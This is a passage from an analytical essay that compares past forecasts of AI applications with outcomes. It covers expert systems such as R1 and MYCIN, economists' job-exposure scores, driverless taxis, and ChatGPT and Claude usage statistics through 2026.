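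Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more pessimistic. Large companies were setting up AI groups with people who had often done little more than read a book on the subject. Schank argued that when these groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to senior Defense Department officials, and research funding would disappear too. John McDermott, who wrote R1, disagreed. He expected that people with inflated hopes would get something useful, though less than they wanted, and would simply become better informed.

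A member of the audience then asked which expert systems of the past five years were successful, apart from R1, which was "fast becoming ancient history". John McDermott named a few, but did not know how regularly companies used most of them or how much money they saved. He said the list would be much longer in a few more years.

He was right about the list, but Schank's forecast about funding was more accurate. *AI winter* (2021) dates the start of the industry's collapse to 1987, three years after the panel. Makers of specialised AI computers lost their market, many start-ups closed or changed their business, and the Pentagon's research agency cut its AI spending. The Fifth Generation project ended in the early 1990s with working parallel computers that hardly anyone outside it wanted, and the Japanese government gave the software away. This was roughly the milder winter that Drew McDermott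 had considered unlikely. Companies kept using the systems that worked, so spending on AI fell much further than use did.

### Why expert systems stayed in narrow jobs

Getting rules out of experts was slow, partly because experts do not know how they do their work. Boden cited eye-movement studies showing that expert radiologists do not scan X-rays the way they say they do. Digital's specialists assured John McDermott that they had told him everything relevant to two parts of the job, but they had left things out. He therefore let his expert system, R1, make mistakes and asked the specialists what it should have done. Within five months this had tripled the number of rules, and the special cases needed twice as many rules as the basic task.

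Writing rules from interviews with experts suited Digital, because the parts of a computer order either fit together or don't. In medicine, experts can disagree about the right answer. In one of the meningitis cases, four of the eight judges prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN had. The other four added a second drug and marked MYCIN's answer unacceptable, so no rule drawn from interviews could have satisfied all eight.

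Once a company had its rules, it had to keep them up to date. Suppose the manufacturer in the invented example brings out a disk drive with a built-in controller. Rule 1 now adds an unnecessary controller, and if the cabinet is full, rule 3 adds another cabinet to hold it. Staff notice the extra cabinet, but rule 3 is correct and the fault is in rule 1. Such a fault is easy to find among three rules but harder to find among the thousands that R1 soon had.

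| | Rules in R1 |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| June 1980, after a complete rewrite | 500 |
| December 1980 | 850 |
| 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that about half of the 6,200 rules in R1 (also called XCON) changed every year, or about 60 a week. R1 still performed well, but it had become so hard to change that Digital was rewriting it in a new language. Boden had warned in 1983 that once a system passes a certain size, the interactions between separately added rules become too difficult to control.

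Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside Digital, suggests that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital's staff needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain R1 themselves. The company later trained maintainers with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Savings of tens of millions of dollars can cover such staff, but a system that saves $100,000 can't pay for many of them, so it will have to stay small and simple.

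R1 was therefore a poor example to generalise from, though people widely did so. Digital had a costly problem that came up many times a day, had clear right answers, and was just small enough for the method. John McDermott thought even the choice of computer had been lucky. The project nearly started with Digital's older PDP-11 line, which had more than ten times as many components, and Digital would then probably never have adopted R1.

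The rules for one job also could not help with another. John McCarthy, whose automatic chauffeur was among the earlier forecasts, observed in 1984 that if MYCIN were told a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. This would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of fluid loss first. MYCIN had rules about bacteria and drugs but none about what keeps people alive. A doctor could catch such an error, but a member of the public, whom Boden expected to become less dependent on doctors, might not.

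Hardware added to the expense. Many expert-system tools ran best on computers designed for Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers preferred. In 1985 INPUT priced the most expensive software packages at $80,000, plus $30,000 for a workstation that served one person. It advised sellers to support the machines their customers already had. Ordinary workstations and personal computers soon ran the same programs well enough for much less money, and the market for Lisp machines disappeared. This ruined their makers, but it probably did little to reduce the use of expert systems. R1 had always run on Digital's own general-purpose computers, and many of DuPont's small systems ran on personal computers.

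### Rules inside ordinary software

At the 1984 panel, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University predicted that useful systems would be "10% AI and 90% other", and that AI might be better off if this kind of work split away from it. Something like that happened. Banks built rules into software that approves loans and flags suspicious card payments. Hospital systems warn doctors when two drugs interact badly. Tax programs ask a chain of questions and apply the tax code to the answers. Manufacturers use sales software to check that the parts of an order fit together, as R1 did. Charles Forgy's method for matching facts against large numbers of rules, which he developed for the family of languages used to write R1, became a standard part of commercial "business rules" software.

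In 1985 INPUT also expected AI to merge into ordinary business applications, a forecast that held up better than the idea of a large separate market. This merging makes the later use of expert systems hard to count, since few people who fill in a tax return on a computer would say they are using an expert system.

### Expert advice on demand

Forecasters expected AI to provide expert advice on demand, and advice is now a leading use of chat assistants. They were arguably wrong only about the method and the customer.

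The forecasts were certainly wrong about how these systems would be built. The assistants that people now ask about a rash or a lease learned from enormous quantities of text, rather than being given rules drawn from interviews with specialists. Boden wrote in 1983 that a program that cannot learn for itself is limited by the time and ability of the programmer who has to supply its knowledge. But she placed machine learning among the problems for long-range research, and expected expert systems to spread without it.

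Some forecasters anticipated the customers better than others. INPUT expected manufacturers, banks and the federal government to pay for expert systems. It had no reason to consider households, because equipment for a single user could cost $110,000. Boden expected the public to consult such programs but gave no date.

The claim that the forecasters had the right use is the weakest of the three. R1, the main evidence in the 1980s that the forecast was coming true, completed technical paperwork for a factory rather than giving advice on demand. MYCIN did give advice, but hospitals did not adopt it. Anyone who had looked in 1990 at which expert systems were worth their cost would have predicted more checking of orders and fault-finding in machines, and would have had little reason to expect millions of people to ask a computer about their health. Without a date or a named group of users, "expert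 advice on demand" also describes a medical website from 2000. The forecasters did recognise that people want a specialist's answer without the wait or the fee, and RAND's panels had already listed automatic diagnosis and legal searches in 1964.

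## 2000–2026: Forecasts of which jobs AI would enter first

After the expert-systems boom ended, economists made many of the forecasts of how computers would change work. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed what became the standard account, in which computers replace people at routine tasks that follow explicit rules, such as bookkeeping. They argued that computers help people with non-routine thinking, such as writing a legal brief, but make little difference to non-routine manual work, such as driving a truck. A year later Levy and Murnane gave the example of a driver turning left across oncoming traffic, which they thought was too complicated to write rules for.

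In 2010 Google revealed that its driverless cars were already travelling on Californian roads, using detailed maps, sensors and software trained on data. Forecasters reasonably concluded that AI could now enter jobs that had no written rules, and many of them predicted that driving would be among the first jobs it entered.

### Driving first, creative work last

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, gave the most detailed account of the new order in which jobs were expected to be automated. They argued that computers could already do almost any task for which enough data existed, except handling objects in cluttered places, thinking creatively, and dealing with people. In a first wave, over "perhaps a decade or two", computers could replace most workers in transport, logistics, offices, and factories. Progress would then slow while engineers worked on dexterity, and jobs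 that depend on creativity or social skill would be automated last.

In 2016 a panel organised by Stanford University published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a forecast for a typical North American city. It covers eight domains: transport, home and service robots, healthcare, education, poor communities, public safety, employment, and entertainment. The panel expected driverless transport to become commonplace soon and to be most people's first experience of AI in a physical body. It was rightly more cautious about robots in homes and offices, which it expected to stay in narrow jobs because reliable machinery is expensive. People now use AI for health questions and schoolwork, but none of the eight domains is writing, programming or conversation with a general assistant.

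The same year, Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, and her colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, and 352 researchers answered. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander compares their median dates with those from a 2022 repeat of the survey. The table shows five of the milestones, with later results added.

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | First achieved |
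|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

Experts surveyed in 2016 expected AI to fold laundry before it could write an essay, and more than four years before it could write a simple program. Their forecasts looked remarkably accurate when Alexander graded the survey in 2023, with six milestones predicted too early and six too late. The largest errors became clear only after that, when AI reached the two mathematical milestones about 26 and 40 years earlier than forecast.

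Even the experts' famous success in predicting when AI would write essays depends on how one combines their answers. Grace and her colleagues' own summary gives 2026 for the essay, three years later than the date Alexander uses, and 2027 for truck driving. On either date, the experts expected AI to write an essay before it could drive a truck, so the idea that driving would come first was common but not universal.

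The 2022 survey's forecasts were much less accurate. By early 2023 AI had reached nine of the milestones, all sooner than the new panel expected and some before the survey had begun. Alexander puts the correlation between the predicted and actual order of the milestones at only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Getting the order wrong is a more serious failure than getting a few dates wrong when the aim is to predict which jobs AI will enter first.

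When OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, the company's head, Sam Altman, wrote that a decade earlier people had expected AI to affect physical work first, then mental work, and perhaps someday creative work. He said it now looked as if the order would be reversed.

### How researchers score a job

A survey of milestones provides little information about a particular job, such as a pharmacist's, so economists have developed ways to estimate the exposure of hundreds of jobs at once. A job's exposure is how much of its work AI could do or speed up.

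Frey and Osborne began with expert opinion. Together with machine-learning researchers, they read the descriptions of 70 jobs and labelled each one 1 if computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They chose only jobs they felt sure about. They then took nine O\*NET ratings that reflect the three obstacles, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and trained a classifier to predict the label from the ratings. The classifier gives each job a score f and turns it into a probability:

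p = 1 / (1 + e^−f)

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 2 gives 88%, and a score of −2 gives 12%. Frey and Osborne applied this to 702 jobs and found that 47% of American employment was in jobs with a probability above 70%.

To test the classifier, the researchers trained it on half of the labelled jobs and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this with a hundred random splits. Given one job they had labelled automatable and one they had labelled not automatable, the classifier ranked the first as more likely to be automated about 89% of the time. This shows that they labelled jobs consistently, but the labels could still have been wrong. The classifier also departed from some of their labels, such as by giving waiters a 94% chance of automation when they had judged that computers could not do all of a waiter's work.

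The O\*NET ratings made physical work look too easy to automate. They measure how difficult a task is for people, and the scale for manual dexterity runs from screwing in a light bulb, through packing oranges quickly, to open-heart surgery. Packing oranges may be very difficult for a robot. Donald Michie had described this mistake in 1973, when he pointed out that people underrate skills they learned in infancy. "The Future of Employment" gave dishwashers a 77% probability of computerisation and operators of excavating machines 94%, although Herbert Simon had named driving earth-moving equipment in 1960 as work that people would keep.

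Frey and Osborne thought creative work was hard to automate for a different reason: people's creative values would have to be stated clearly enough to put into a program. Builders of expert systems had faced the same problem. But this reasoning fits badly with Frey and Osborne's own argument that enough data makes explicit rules unnecessary, since few human activities have left more data than writing. They also suggested that algorithms might learn from large databases of code to write programs to a person's specification, yet their classifier gave developers of software applications a 4% chance of automation.

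In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020), the economist Michael Webb used patents instead of a panel. Webb extracted pairs of verbs and objects, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from the titles of AI patents and looked for similar pairs in O\*NET's task descriptions. A job scores high if many of its tasks resemble patented inventions. Chemical engineers and clinical laboratory technicians were among the most exposed. The method does not depend on anyone's guess about the future, and Webb could measure jobs' exposure to robots, ordinary software and AI separately. But companies patent what they hope to sell, and they probably have more reason to patent a way of inspecting blood samples than a way of drafting an email.

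Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans linked applications of AI, such as image recognition and translation, to human abilities in O\*NET, such as understanding speech or judging distance. They scored each job by how much it needs the abilities in which AI has advanced. When they adapted the measure to language models in 2023, telemarketers scored highest, followed by several kinds of university teacher. A weakness is that the same ability can serve very different purposes, as with telemarketers and hostage negotiators, who both need to speak clearly.

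Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked a narrower question about each task: could a language model at least halve the time it takes a person, without lowering the quality? Raters put each task in one of three groups:

- E0: the model would not save that much time.
- E1: the model could do so on its own, through something like ChatGPT.
- E2: the model could do so only with additional software built around it.

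Their main measure of a job's exposure gives half weight to tasks that need additional software, because somebody has to build the software and persuade people to use it:

exposure = E1 + 0.5 × E2

Here E1 and E2 are the percentages of the job's tasks in those groups. If two of a job's ten tasks are E1 and four are E2, its exposure is 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40%.

The choice to give E2 tasks half weight greatly affects the result. By the human ratings, the average job is 14% exposed if only E1 tasks count, 30% if E2 tasks count half, and 46% if they count in full. Eloundou and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate the tasks, and it agreed with the human raters on about two thirds of them. Many of the human raters had experience judging OpenAI's models but not doing the jobs, which the researchers acknowledge as a source of bias. Theirs is a capability forecast that does not predict when people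 would adopt the technology, though others have often used it to predict adoption.

### A writer's job, scored twice

The methods can disagree completely about the same job. Frey and Osborne did not label writers and authors by hand. Their classifier compared the job's nine ratings with those of the labelled jobs and gave it a 3.8% chance of automation, lower than that of about four fifths of all jobs. It gave technical writers, whom the researchers had labelled as fully automatable, an 89% chance.

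Ten years later, the human raters in the study by Eloundou and colleagues judged that language models could halve the time for every task a writer does, if one includes tasks that need additional software. The job's exposure with the half weight was 82.5%. These two results are enough to work out the groups:

E1 + E2 = 100

E1 + 0.5 × E2 = 82.5

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.5 × E2 = 17.5, so E2 is 35% and E1 is 65%. The raters judged that a model alone could halve the time for about two thirds of a writer's tasks, and that software built around it could do the same for the rest.

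The figures of 3.8% and 82.5% do not strictly contradict each other, because 3.8% is the probability that computers could take over the whole job and 82.5% is the share of tasks they could speed up. A writer might finish every task in half the time and still have a job. The distinction between tasks and jobs also affected answers in Grace's survey, where the experts' median date for machines doing better and cheaper work than people was 2061 when the question was about every task and 2138 when it was about every occupation.

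The rankings conflict, however. Writers went from among the least exposed jobs in 2013 to among the most exposed in 2023, and interpreters and translators went from a 38% chance of automation to 82.4% exposure. Eloundou and colleagues compared their scores with earlier ones across about 680 jobs. With the other measures held constant, jobs that Frey and Osborne had rated as easier to automate tended to have slightly lower exposure to language models. Exposure tended to be higher in jobs that Webb scored higher for AI and lower in jobs he scored higher for robots, and it was mostly unrelated to the scores of Felten and colleagues.

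### The scores against recorded use

Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft ran the first large test of these scores against what people did with a general chat assistant. They scored each job on the work activities that made up at least 0.05% of Copilot use, giving more weight to those that Copilot completed successfully, that it could cover broadly, and that matter most in the job. These Copilot-based scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the 2023 exposure ratings, so each measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Writers and translators were among the ten highest-scoring jobs. If anything, the 2023 ratings were too low for some desk jobs, such as proofreading and software development.

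That is a good result for a forecast made within months of ChatGPT's release, though it probably slightly overstates how well the method works. Both measures rely on O\*NET's descriptions of what people do at work, so they share its omissions. Both also concern AI that works with text, so low scores for roofers and nursing assistants were easy to predict.

Forecasts of how AI use would vary with pay were less successful. Frey and Osborne expected computers to replace mainly low-paid workers, whereas Eloundou and colleagues found exposure higher in better-paid jobs. In the Copilot data, the correlation with pay was only 0.13. Webb predicted that exposure to AI would peak near the 90th percentile of wages. In 2025, Handa and colleagues at Anthropic checked this against Claude's logs and found that use peaked somewhat lower, among jobs with middling to high pay, and fell off among the lowest-paid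 and highest-paid jobs. Programmers made up much of that peak, so it might be elsewhere in another company's logs.

In March 2026 Anthropic compared the exposure ratings with Claude's usage logs, task by task. Of the recorded use that matched a job task, 97% was for tasks that the raters had thought a language model could speed up, with or without additional software. The raters had placed roughly half of all tasks outside that group, so this is strong evidence that they knew where AI would be useful.

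Anthropic then estimated how much of each job Claude already covers. It counted only tasks with enough work-related use and gave full weight to those that people hand over entirely. The table compares some of these estimates with the 2013 forecasts.

| Job | Chance of automation, 2013 forecast | Tasks covered by Claude, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 99% | 67% |
| Customer service representatives | 55% | Between 67% and 75% |
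| Computer programmers | 48% | 75% |
| Motorcycle mechanics | 79% | None |
| Bartenders | 77% | None |
| Dishwashers | 77% | None |

The 2013 forecast was right about data entry and much other office work. Anthropic (2026) reports that office and administrative tasks rose to 13% of the requests that businesses' own software sent to Claude in November 2025. A chat assistant's logs are a less decisive test of the forecast for mechanics, bartenders and dishwashers, because they would not record the use of a dishwashing robot, though most restaurants do not have one.

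Frey and Osborne also got the order wrong within law. They gave paralegals a 94% chance of automation and lawyers 3.5%, because they expected computers to take over legal research first. Tomlinson and colleagues scored lawyers and judges at 0.17 and legal support workers at only 0.06. But their data come from a free public chatbot in 2024, so they exclude the specialised research tools that law firms buy.

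The 2023 ratings put jobs in roughly the right order, but actual use was far lower than a careless reader might infer from them. In computing and mathematical jobs, a language model could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Anthropic found that Claude covered 33%. About 30% of American workers were in jobs with no measurable coverage. The raters considered authorising repeat prescriptions fully exposed, but Claude's logs contained no sign of it. A model could help with the paperwork, but the law, the pharmacy's software and the need for somebody to check the result are obstacles.

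Part of this gap comes from how Anthropic measures coverage. It gives a task half weight if people work through it together with Claude, and it doesn't count work done with ChatGPT or Copilot. A third estimate comes from a survey, published in June 2026, in which Anthropic asked about 9,700 regular Claude users what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own. People in jobs with high exposure by the other two measures tended to give high answers, but the answers were higher than the coverage in the logs and lower than the theoretical exposure. Regular users of AI are likely to be more impressed by it than their colleagues are, so the average worker's answer might well be closer to the coverage in the logs.

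Many people made a similar mistake when they took Frey and Osborne's 2013 figure of 47% as a forecast of lost jobs. Frey and Osborne had said they were not estimating how many jobs would disappear. They had partly modelled their method on an earlier attempt to identify jobs that companies could move abroad. Anthropic points out that this attempt marked about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable, and that most of them were still growing healthily ten years later. By early 2026, unemployment had not clearly risen in the jobs where Claude is used most, although there were tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer people in their early twenties for those jobs.

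Exposure scores are also a poor guide to usage shares. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Copilot for businesses, found almost no relationship between an activity's share of work in the whole economy and its share of Copilot use. The correlation was −0.01 when use was measured by what users wanted to achieve, and 0.17 when it was measured by what Copilot did. A forecaster who knew that AI can help with two activities, and that people spend ten times as long on one of them, would therefore not know which would be the larger use.

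Altman was largely right that AI would reach physical work later than people had thought, but it reached clerical and creative work at about the same time rather than simply reversing the expected order. In the Copilot scores, media and communication workers rank highest at 0.38, but art and design workers, at 0.20, rank below secretaries, at 0.24. AI also entered creative activities faster than creative jobs. Anthropic found that only 13% of the conversations in which Claude produced creative writing were for work, compared with 80% for marketing copy. Most of the personal creative-writing conversations involved things like fan fiction, invented worlds and poetry. Whether a job consists mainly of handling text seems to have mattered more than how creative it is.

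### Driverless taxis and household robots

Data on chatbot use can't test forecasts about driving. In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years. His forecast was specific enough to check, and it was badly wrong. In 2021 nearly every Lyft car still had a human driver. General Motors, which had invested in Lyft and owned the driverless-taxi company Cruise, stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in 2024, a year after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco.

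Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, continued, and by the end of 2025 it was selling about 450,000 driverless rides a week in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The Chinese company Baidu was providing about 250,000 a week. Uber, by comparison, handled more than 30 million trips a day, nearly all with human drivers. Forecasters who expected computers to be able to drive taxis, companies to sell the service and the public to choose it were right. Those who expected it to replace most drivers by the early 2020s were wrong. But Frey and Osborne, who gave taxi drivers an 89% chance of automation, allowed "perhaps a decade or two", and the second decade runs until 2033.

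A physical use of AI should spread more slowly than a chat assistant, even if it eventually becomes very large. People in a new city can use a chat assistant as soon as they open a browser, but a driverless taxi company has to buy cars, map streets, find depots and get permission, then do much of this again in the next city. Its mistakes can also kill people. Frey and Osborne mentioned regulation and cheap labour as possible causes of delay but left both out of their probabilities.

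Cai and colleagues estimate that 72% of the market value of AI is in activities that deal with information, six times the share in physical activities. Their estimate includes 20.8 million robots of various kinds. Creating information accounts for half of the 72%.

In homes, the successful robots still do one job each, such as vacuuming or mowing a lawn. Robots for general housework are only beginning to reach customers. In 2024 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot that could take clothes out of a dryer and fold them, though more slowly than a person. A year later 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid home robot, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. If NEO has not learned a chore, the owner can let a 1X employee steer it remotely, so some of the housework still relies on human labour. Frey and Osborne's 2013 judgement that computers could not do all the work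 of maids and housekeeping cleaners has so far been a better forecast than the 69% probability of automation that their classifier gave.

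## 2020–2026: What chat assistants were expected to do and what people ask of them

Forecasters who ranked jobs by how soon AI would enter them seldom imagined a single assistant that would answer anyone's questions on any subject. OpenAI, which built the first popular assistant of this kind, was also surprised by it.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

In June 2020 OpenAI gave selected developers access to GPT-3, a language model that continued any text they sent it. The company suggested using it for search by meaning, chat, customer service, story generation, office tools, text comprehension and work in languages other than English. Its examples included AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, and French grammar correction for the language-learning company Duolingo. The office tools were meant to summarise email discussions and expand bullet points into prose.

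Developers went on to build nearly every kind of product on OpenAI's list, so the list was a good forecast of products. But it did not help predict the dominant use, because OpenAI did not say which items would matter most. OpenAI also expected other companies to build a separate product for each purpose, as forecasters in the 1970s had. It admitted that it was hard to predict how its models would later be used, and gave this as one reason for keeping GPT-3 on its own servers instead of publishing it.

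In 2022 OpenAI wrote that it had at first viewed GPT-3 as an internal research artifact, not the product it became, and had therefore filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" to collect feedback. The announcement included four sample conversations, in which people fixed code, asked how burglars break into houses, learned about a theorem and wrote a note to a neighbour. These examples match later use fairly well, but OpenAI chose them to show how the model handled follow-up questions, so they hardly count as a forecast.

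More than a million people signed up for ChatGPT within five days of its release. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, told *MIT Technology Review* a few months later that he had expected it to gain a following but not to become so popular. Developers had been able to use similar models for most of 2022. The main change was a free chat window that anyone could use, so even a perfect forecast of AI capabilities for 2022 would not have predicted how quickly people signed up.

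After ChatGPT's release, many people assumed it would be used mainly for work. In OpenAI's recorded discussion *How People Really Use ChatGPT* (2025), the Harvard economist David Deming recalls an early idea that people would mostly use it for workplace tasks and to replace work.

### A scenario for 2026, written in 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, had done better than this in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. His *What 2026 looks like* tells a story of the next five years, year by year. The best data for checking it come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), in which Deming, OpenAI's chief economist Aaron Chatterji and five colleagues classified messages from about 1.1 million conversations.

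| Kokotajlo's claim | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: people pay for chatbots mainly because they are fun | True of some companion apps, but companies were also paying for marketing copy and programmers for code completion | Partly right |
| 2024: growth slows because chatbots have already won over most people who enjoy them | ChatGPT went from about 100 million weekly users in late 2023 to 300 million in late 2024 | Wrong |
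| 2026: hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly | ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by mid-2025 | Right |
| 2026: they mostly want help with everyday things | Guidance, writing and information made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT messages | Right |
| 2026: assistants order goods on request | OpenAI added purchases in 2025, but only about 2% of messages concerned products to buy | Right about the product, but a small use |
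| 2026: companions play video games with their owners | Games and role-play made up 0.4% of ChatGPT messages | Not a common use of ChatGPT |
| 2026: most people also chat for fun | Small talk, personal reflection and games made up about 4% of messages, but the claim was about people | Unclear from messages |

The claim about everyday help deserves the most credit. Kokotajlo's examples were asking whether to wear shorts, ordering toothpaste and checking that a cover letter sounded professional. Everyday advice and feedback on one's own writing turned out to be very common requests, and hardly anyone else had made them central to a forecast.

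He was less accurate about how chatbots would develop. In his story they start as entertainment and begin to merge with practical assistants only around 2024, whereas ChatGPT was a practical assistant from its first week. His focus on entertainment is probably why he expected growth to stall, since fewer people want to chat for fun than need help with tasks like writing an email.

Kokotajlo gave no probabilities or usage shares, so neither the Brier score nor the distance score applies. "Help with everyday things" is also so broad that it would have been hard to miss completely. People remember this scenario partly because it did well, so it shows that a good forecast was possible, but not that forecasters in general were good.

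### What people typed into ChatGPT

Chatterji and colleagues sampled messages that adults had sent on consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model labelled each message, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers checked the labelling against human judgments of messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share. The model had no information about the user's job or education, so it had to infer from the text alone whether a message was for work.

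| Topic | Share of messages | Largest parts |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.3% | Tutoring and teaching 10.2%, how-to advice 8.5%, health, fitness and beauty 5.7% |
| Writing | 28.1% | Editing or criticising the user's text 10.6%, personal writing 8.0%, translation 4.5% |
| Seeking information | 21.3% | Facts about people, places and things 18.3% |
| Technical help | 7.5% | Programming 4.2%, mathematics 3.0% |
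| Multimedia | 6.0% | Making images 4.2% |
| Self-expression | 4.3% | Small talk 2.0%, relationships and personal reflection 1.9% |
| Other or unclear | 4.6% | |

Which use is most common depends on how one draws the categories. Practical guidance leads writing by only 0.2 points, and it would fall well behind if tutoring were a separate category. Among the narrow topics, looking up facts is the most common by a wide margin. Translation, which RAND's panel had expected by 1972, is slightly more common than programming.

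Deming, an economist who had already run national surveys of AI use, expected programming to make up a much larger share of ChatGPT use than it did. In Harvard Gazette's *The fear* (2025), he calls people's use of ChatGPT "more wholesome and practical" than he had expected, and in the recorded discussion he says that neither writing code nor therapy is close to being the dominant use. His surprise is useful evidence because few people had published forecasts of usage shares that anyone could check. If he was surprised by the mix, most other people's private forecasts were probably no better.

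Personal use grew quickly. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of the total, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Here’s What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*. That does not mean people stopped using ChatGPT for work. *What ChatGPT Users Want* puts the growth in non-work messages at about eightfold and in work messages at more than threefold. Out of every 100 messages at the start, 53 were not for work and 47 were. If the 53 grow 8 times and the 47 grow 3.4 times, the new share is:

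(53 × 8) / (53 × 8 + 47 × 3.4) = 424 / 584 = 73%

The amount of work use of ChatGPT more than tripled, but work became a minor part of total use, so a forecast of either change would have been right.

More than two thirds of the growth in non-work use came from changes within groups of people who had signed up at the same time, rather than from new users. Perhaps people discovered over time that ChatGPT was also good for recipes and holiday plans. But the sample excludes business accounts, so when an employer buys ChatGPT for its staff, their work messages leave the data while their personal messages stay. Personal use then makes up a larger share of their recorded messages even if their habits have not changed.

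Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by what the user wanted. They counted a message as "asking" if the user wanted information or advice, "doing" if the user wanted ChatGPT to produce something, and "expressing" if the user wanted neither. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the shares at 49% asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. Among work messages, the share of doing rises to 56%. Asking grew faster than doing over the year, and users seemed most satisfied with the answers to asking messages.

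This fits poorly with economists' exposure scores, which are built from tasks and so suit "doing" much better than "asking". The scores also suggest that teachers would use AI mainly to teach and salespeople mainly to sell. But Deming told the Harvard Gazette that the top work use was documenting and recording information among educators, and making decisions and solving problems among salespeople. People in very different jobs ask for similar help, so a job's task list is a poor guide to what its holders will ask AI to help with.

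The shares also moved fast enough to make forecasting hard. Between July 2024 and July 2025, writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages, information rose from 14% to 24%, technical help fell from about 12% to 5%, and practical guidance stayed at 29%. Everything else therefore rose from about 9% to 18%. A forecaster who had seen the 2024 figures and predicted no change would have scored:

distance = ½ × (12 + 10 + 7 + 0 + 9) = 19 points

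That is for a single year, on a list of only five categories, by someone who already had the best data in the world.

### ChatGPT in 2026

OpenAI has continued these statistics in its Signals releases, and the 26 October 2026 release includes data through September. Practical advice is the largest category, at 28.1% of requests (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Information-seeking makes up about one message in five, roughly the same share as writing (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*). Work accounts for 32.2% of requests, down from 51.6% (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*).

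Joining these figures to those of the 2025 study would be misleading, because OpenAI appears to have revised the whole series. Southern notes that the new release shows a smaller rise in information-seeking than earlier data did. In the 2025 study, work was 27% of messages in mid-2025 and information-seeking was 24%, so combining the two sets could falsely suggest that work use has since risen and information-seeking has fallen. In both versions, writing and work have lost share since 2024 and practical advice has barely changed.

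Coding help is down to 4.6% in the same release. OpenAI's earlier releases combined programming with mathematics and data analysis, so this figure may well cover all three. It is a poor measure of how much programming people do with AI, because it leaves out OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) says that coding agents are probably drawing technical work away from chat.

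The clearest recent gain is in making and analysing images and other media. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia reached 7.8% of messages in the second quarter of 2026, and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. OpenAI had released a new image generator in April. A forecaster could not have predicted this share from people's needs alone, because it depended on when OpenAI improved the product.

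OpenAI presents the same data as evidence that people are moving from asking AI questions to having it do tasks. Its main support is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it. That comparison does not show a change over time. If work messages are mostly "doing" and their share of all messages is falling, overall use could easily be shifting away from "doing".

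A similar problem affects the claim that people find more uses as time passes. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people had tried twice as many of 53 kinds of task as in their first 28 days. But this count is cumulative, so it can't fall, and it includes tasks that people tried once and never repeated. They also sent 50% more messages per day, which is better evidence that they found ChatGPT useful.

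### Why other services look different

Programming appears far more important in the logs of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic reports that computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude's website in February 2026. When it instead classified conversations from spring 2026 by what Claude produced, code and other technical work made up only about a sixth. The two measures can differ because someone who asks why a program is slow has a computing task but may leave with an explanation and no code.

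Anthropic reports that, by that second method, the most common results were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Personal conversations most often produced explanations (25%) or recommendations (22%), and seldom a document (6%). These results resemble ChatGPT use much more than the 35% figure does. At weekends, when personal use rises, conversations shift from business letters and slides to medical questions, investment advice and emotional support.

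The two companies also define personal use differently. Anthropic counts coursework separately, while OpenAI classifies messages only by whether they are part of "work/employment", so homework presumably counts as non-work. In February 2026, 42% of Claude conversations were personal and 12% were coursework, which makes 54% non-work. That total, rather than the 42%, should be compared with ChatGPT's 73% in 2025 or roughly 68% in 2026. ChatGPT's non-work share is still higher, but the gap is smaller than it first appears.

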